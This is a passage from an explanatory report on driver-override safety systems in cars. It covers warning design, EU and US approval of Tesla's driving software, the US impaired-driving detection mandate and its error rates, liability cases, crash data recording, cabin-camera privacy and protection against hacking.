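The evidence is strongest for quiet operation. In the IIHS study, drivers were more likely to keep lane systems on when the warning was a vibration instead of a sound. Visual speed warnings were on in 71 per cent of cars, compared with only 14 per cent for audible ones. In the racing study described earlier, drivers felt more in control with frequent small corrections than with rarer, larger ones. But a visual warning is easy to miss, and drivers may not know that a quiet system exists. Brake's *Vehicle safety systems and the future of driving* found that only 36 per cent of 2,033 British drivers surveyed in 2023 knew for certain which safety features their car had.

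The evidence is mixed on whether an explanation after the event could fill that gap. In a study of 32 people in a simulated automated car, explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust than explanations given afterwards (Du and colleagues, 2019). A guardian system that acts at the last safe moment has no time to explain first. However, the F-16 studies suggest that learning the cause of a fault helps preserve trust.

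Huang and colleagues suggest telling the driver that emergency braking has avoided a collision. After a false activation this would be untrue, much as Autoland's message about the King Air's pilots was. The car should instead report what it detected and did, for example "braked for an object ahead", and let the driver view the recording once parked. A driver who sees that the object was a shadow can then calibrate their trust in the system, lowering it when the light is similar.

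Practice activations let operators experience a takeover before they need one. F-16 pilots can press a button to start an automatic recovery. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, a flight doctor's account, describes a demonstration that began at about 20,000 feet, with the jet upside down and diving at 30 degrees. Pilots practised these recoveries in training from the second year of Lyons's study, and Lyons credits the practice with making the manoeuvre familiar. This practice can't teach pilots how reliable the automatic trigger is, because they start the recovery themselves. Carmakers could offer similar practice on a closed course with a soft target, which would at least teach drivers not to fight the brakes or the wheel.

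Finally, a system that keeps driving after a rescue needs monitoring to stop people from triggering it deliberately so that it drives for them. Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion can engage when a driver reaches towards the back seat, so a driver might learn to do this on purpose. Warnings alone may not prevent it. Mueller and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they kept doing other things between warnings. After repeated takeovers for distraction, a car could instead stop at the next safe place and disable its convenience features for the rest of the day. It should leave emergency braking on, because switching that off would also endanger people in front of the car.

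## Laws, approval, records and liability

In Europe, a carmaker needs a regulator's permission before it sells a system that can overrule the driver. In the United States, it usually doesn't, and the regulator acts afterwards if the system proves dangerous.

### Approval before and after release

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations use *type approval*, in which a national authority checks a new vehicle or component before anyone may sell it. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates later.

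| | Before release | When an update adds a function | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | National authority tests the design | Authority must approve changes to approved functions | Manufacturer reports; authority can demand changes |
| US cars | Manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards | Same, with no permission needed | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
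| US aviation | FAA certifies the design for each aircraft model | FAA must approve significant changes | Mandatory repair orders and accident investigations |

No US standard covers automatic emergency steering, so Tesla could send Automatic Collision Evasion to American cars without regulatory approval. In Europe, UN Regulation 79 allows emergency steering only for a limited time. A feature that keeps driving afterwards would probably need an exemption.

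The American approach relies on evidence from real crashes, so regulators find problems only after crashes have happened. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use, some from as early as 2018, and found a pattern of collisions with hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, a summary of the investigation, lists 14 deaths. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

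NHTSA can question manufacturers sooner. In 2025 Topka, who directs its defects office, wrote to Tesla about a feature that would encourage drowsy drivers to use Full Self-Driving, although Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver. She could demand an explanation, but Tesla did not need her approval for the feature.

### How Europe reviewed Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not fit the European rules, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains the exemption procedure the company used. The manufacturer must show that its technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One country can then approve the technology provisionally, other countries may recognise that approval, and a committee of member states votes on extending the approval to the whole EU.

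If the committee agrees, the European Commission must adapt the rules, and after about two years every manufacturer can use the technology. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that this turns one company's application into general policy and that the committee meets behind closed doors.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of tests by the agency and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. Even if the system made no serious error in that distance, this would show only that such errors happen less than once every 600,000 km. RDW also reports that Dutch cars with the system later drove 24 million km "without any relevant incidents", but doesn't define a relevant incident. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 850,000 km, cars would have about 28 crashes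 in 24 million km, so either RDW doesn't count most ordinary collisions as relevant incidents or the system's record is remarkably good.

Other regulators found problems that the Dutch had accepted. Traficom was concerned that a driver who needs to intervene must first grip a wheel that may already be turning. Drivers could also set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut that margin to 10 per cent, tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

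Emails obtained by Reuters give some reason to doubt the Dutch review's independence. According to Electrek's *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026), Tesla disputed RDW's €365,000 bill and argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector present. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

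Software updates can change how a car behaves after it has been approved. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for updates and to return to the approval authority when an update affects an approved function. The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether it does. According to Traficom, owners of cars already on the road usually need no new inspection, because the approval covers the car with the new software installed.

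Approval before release also depends on what the manufacturer discloses. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 now requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, but American carmakers have no comparable duty.

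### The US mandate against impaired driving

Congress has ordered a takeover function for all new American passenger cars, but NHTSA has not yet written the rule. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, requires technology that detects impairment "passively", meaning without action by the driver. NHTSA's latest report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), quotes the definition. The technology must recognise impairment from the driver's performance, detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or do both. It must then be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

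The final rule was due in November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA has so far published only a request for information, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), which drew more than 3,000 comments. The law also requires a progress report at least once a year, but the February 2026 report came 14 months after the previous one and gave no date for a proposal. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reports that NHTSA still had not proposed a rule by late October. Carmakers will have at least two years to comply after a final rule is issued, so no car will have to carry the technology before the end of 2028.

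Developers are working on three kinds of sensor:

- **Breath sensors** measure alcohol in the air the driver exhales. Several states are testing them in government vehicles, but in a version that requires the driver to breathe towards the sensor.
- **Touch sensors** shine light into the skin of a finger, for example on the start button, and estimate the alcohol in the tissue.
- **Cameras and driving data** reveal signs of impairment, such as unusual eye movements or weaving. Most existing systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness instead.

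NHTSA found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving states in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology "already exists today", which is true only of prototypes and systems that do not meet the law's definition.

### How many sober drivers would it stop?

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, or 622 million a day, and 127 million trips by alcohol-impaired drivers in 2020, about one trip in 1,800. The table uses the base-rate method applied earlier to sudden illness and assumes the detector checks every trip and catches 99.9 per cent of impaired drivers.

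| Sober drivers wrongly stopped | Number per day | Share of all stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.2 million | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 622,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,200 | 98% |

A detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would stop about 227 million sober trips a year. NHTSA estimates "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at that accuracy, and does not explain in its report why its figure is so much lower. It knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent.

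A second test, such as a breath test, would reduce wrongful stops. If only 1 in 100 of the sober drivers whom the car had stopped also failed the breath test, wrongful stops would fall from 622,000 a day to about 6,200. The law requires passive detection, but its definition does not rule out an active test for drivers who want to contest a stop.

The potential benefit is also very large. In 2023, crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people. NHTSA puts the cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion. A detector that prevented half of those deaths while wrongly stopping one sober driver in 1,000 would save about $360 per wrongful stop, probably more than most delayed trips are worth. If it wrongly stopped one in 100, it would save only $36 per wrongful stop. These figures exclude the price of the equipment and trips such as a drive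 to hospital, where a wrongful stop could be fatal.

The simplest response to a drunk driver is to prevent a parked car from moving. If the car detects impairment only once it is moving, it has to reach a safe state, and NHTSA warns that stopping in a lane may have "significant unintended consequences". The agency also needs a repeatable test that doesn't depend on drunk volunteers, so it has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

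### The "kill switch" dispute

On 22 January 2026 the House rejected Representative Thomas Massie's amendment to defund the mandate by 268 votes to 164 (Hoodline, 2026). In July, Representative Scott Perry introduced the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which would repeal the mandate. He cited privacy and cost (McGreevy, 2026). Two of the mandate's supporters in Congress, Dingell and Lujan (2025), pressed NHTSA to implement it fully.

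*Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject the claim in some social media posts that the government will be able to switch cars off remotely from 2027. The law's definition doesn't mention remote control, and a detector could make the decision entirely inside the car.

The law requires equipment that can stop a car from operating, and a sober driver stranded at night is no better off if that decision was made in the car rather than remotely. The critics' strongest argument is the error rate, and NHTSA largely agrees with them on this. Supporters can fairly answer that a passive system would leave most sober drivers undisturbed, and that drunk drivers also kill people who had no choice about the risk. The dispute would be much easier to settle if NHTSA stated the maximum error rate it would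 accept, which it has not yet done.

### Who is liable

After an ordinary crash, victims usually claim against the driver, or against the manufacturer if a defect contributed. A takeover makes it harder to determine whom to claim against, because control may pass between the driver and the system in the last second before the crash.

If the machine takes over and causes a crash, the manufacturer is the natural defendant, because the driver did not command the manoeuvre. Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, so juries had to decide only how much it should pay. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that its own update introduced. Courts can order the company to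 disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses.

An accident doesn't prove that the system was defective. If the system brakes a car for a real obstacle and a lorry hits the car from behind, the lorry driver may be at fault for following too closely.

When the machine fails to take over, the driver has usually created the danger, and the victim has to show that the system should have prevented it. In *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), the Arizona Supreme Court held that federal policy did not block a mother from suing over a Jeep sold without automatic emergency braking, which was then an optional extra. The court did not decide whether the Jeep was defective.

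An unconscious driver may not be liable. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that a lorry driver was not negligent when low blood sugar, from a condition he did not know he had, caused him to crash. If a vehicle in such a crash had a guardian system that did not intervene, the system's manufacturer might be the only party the victim could sue.

Manufacturers probably face a greater legal risk from a wrongful takeover than from a missed one, because a careless driver usually shares the blame for a missed takeover. This gives them a reason to make their systems slow to take over, even where earlier intervention would save more lives.

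A manufacturer can be liable for a crash even when the driver overrode its system, if the design encouraged the driver to rely on that system. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot held down the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, while he reached for a dropped phone. His car hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her companion. Tesla blamed the driver, but the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Other courts do not have to follow the jury's verdict.

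Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes it simpler to compensate victims of self-driving cars. The insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Act covers only vehicles that can lawfully drive themselves without supervision, so a guardian system, which takes over from a human driver, falls outside it. Extending the rule to takeovers would spare victims from having to prove who was in control.

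### What the car must record

An investigator who wants to judge a takeover afterwards needs a recording of:

- what the sensors detected, and whether they were working
- the system's estimate of the operator, with the measurements behind it
- each warning and the operator's response
- the operator's commands and the machine's commands, stored separately
- when control changed, and what triggered the change
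- the software version.

The commands have to be separate because the angle of the front wheels alone doesn't show whether the driver or the machine turned them.

Ordinary crash recorders keep too little data to cover an emergency stop and the events that led to it. The US standard for them has long specified five seconds of data before a crash, and a 2024 amendment extends this to 20. Under Euro NCAP's timings, a car may travel for 11 seconds after the driver's eyes close before it starts an emergency stop. Stopping from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 7.5 seconds. If the car hits something at the end of that stop, a five-second recording would miss both the driver's eyes closing and the warning, while a 20-second recording would just include them.

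Crash recorders also save data only after a sudden change of speed or an airbag deployment, so they may save nothing when a system brakes needlessly without causing a collision. A takeover should itself trigger a recording. German law already requires highly automated cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, but those data do not show why the system acted.

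Victims also need access to the recording. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

### Tesla's redacted and sealed files

In its mandatory reports to NHTSA on the two Teslas that were stationary on freeways, Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek reports that Tesla makes the same redactions in 99.9 per cent of its reports. NHTSA can read the full reports, but by October 2025 it had opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many of them months after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

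The Washington Post sued NHTSA to obtain the missing details. The newspaper argued that the agency was withholding critical information about the technology and circumstances of crashes, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Electrek reports Tesla's reply that competitors could use software version information to judge how well each version worked and count the crashes linked to it.

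*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge largely sided with Tesla, holding that the software versions and crash descriptions were confidential but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-area data would cause harm.

Tesla's commercial concern may be genuine, but outside researchers would also use crash counts by software version to find out whether an update had made the cars more dangerous. Regulators could publish the version numbers after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors. They could also publish crash rates for each version without the underlying reports.

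The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has kept its safety review of Tesla's Full Self-Driving secret. It told Reuters that publishing the review would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026) that Tesla asked for confirmation that RDW would "never" release the documents. RDW said it had reached its decision independently. Six other European regulators also refused to publish test data. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argued that the tests and results should be public.

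ETSC, the European road safety group, wants independent investigators to treat crashes involving assisted driving like aviation incidents and publish their findings, because a software fault can affect every car running the same version. This could protect genuine secrets better than publishing all the files, since investigators could study them and release only what explains the crash. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board for roads.

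When Popa described the redacted reports and the sealed Dutch file in September 2026, observers expected an EU vote on Tesla's system in October, but it did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the October meeting had only 25 minutes for discussion. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reports that officials postponed the next meeting to 15 December.

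Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. On 4 December France announced it would vote in favour. Claims Journal reports that a rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted.

### Cameras in the cabin

A camera that detects sleep can also record arguments, passengers and phone screens, and a system that detects alcohol may produce evidence of a crime. Drivers have reason to worry about who gets this data. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of failing to get proper consent before selling data on customers' locations and driving behaviour, some of which insurers used to set premiums.

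EU Regulation 2019/2144 forbids drowsiness and distraction monitoring systems from recording continuously or sharing their data with third parties, and requires them to delete the data immediately after processing. In the US, Section 24220's definition sets no limits on what data a car may keep or share, and NHTSA lists privacy among the problems it must resolve before proposing a rule.

Deleting cabin video immediately protects drivers' privacy but may destroy the evidence for a takeover. A car could store measurements, such as "eyes closed for 6.2 seconds", and not the video. This would reveal much less about the people inside, but investigators could not check whether the software had mistaken narrow eyes for closed ones. A better compromise would be to save a short encrypted clip only when the car takes control, keep it in the car, and release it only with the driver's consent or a court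 order.

### Keeping attackers out

A guardian system must be able to brake and steer against the driver's wishes, so an attacker who controls its software can do the same. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, broke into a Jeep through its mobile data connection, cut its power on a motorway and, at low speed, disabled its brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. UN Regulation 155 now requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks to get type approval, but in the United States NHTSA offers only voluntary guidance.

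The safest design accepts no live driving commands from outside the vehicle. Air traffic controllers cannot redirect an aircraft that Autoland is flying. This is inconvenient for them, but it also prevents an attacker from redirecting the aircraft by imitating a controller. Designers should also separate the takeover computer from the entertainment system and phone connections, so that breaking into either of those does not give access to the takeover computer.

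The car must still accept software updates, but it should install only those that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. Anyone who stole the signing key could alter every car at once, and releasing updates to a few cars at a time would limit the damage. A separate controller that no remote update can change could also enforce limits on the takeover computer, for example by blocking sharp steering at motorway speed unless an independent sensor confirms an obstacle.

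Such a sensor would also help against attacks that don't tamper with the software. Researchers have made cars brake by projecting an image of a person onto the road. A camera may mistake the projection for a pedestrian, but radar would detect nothing there.
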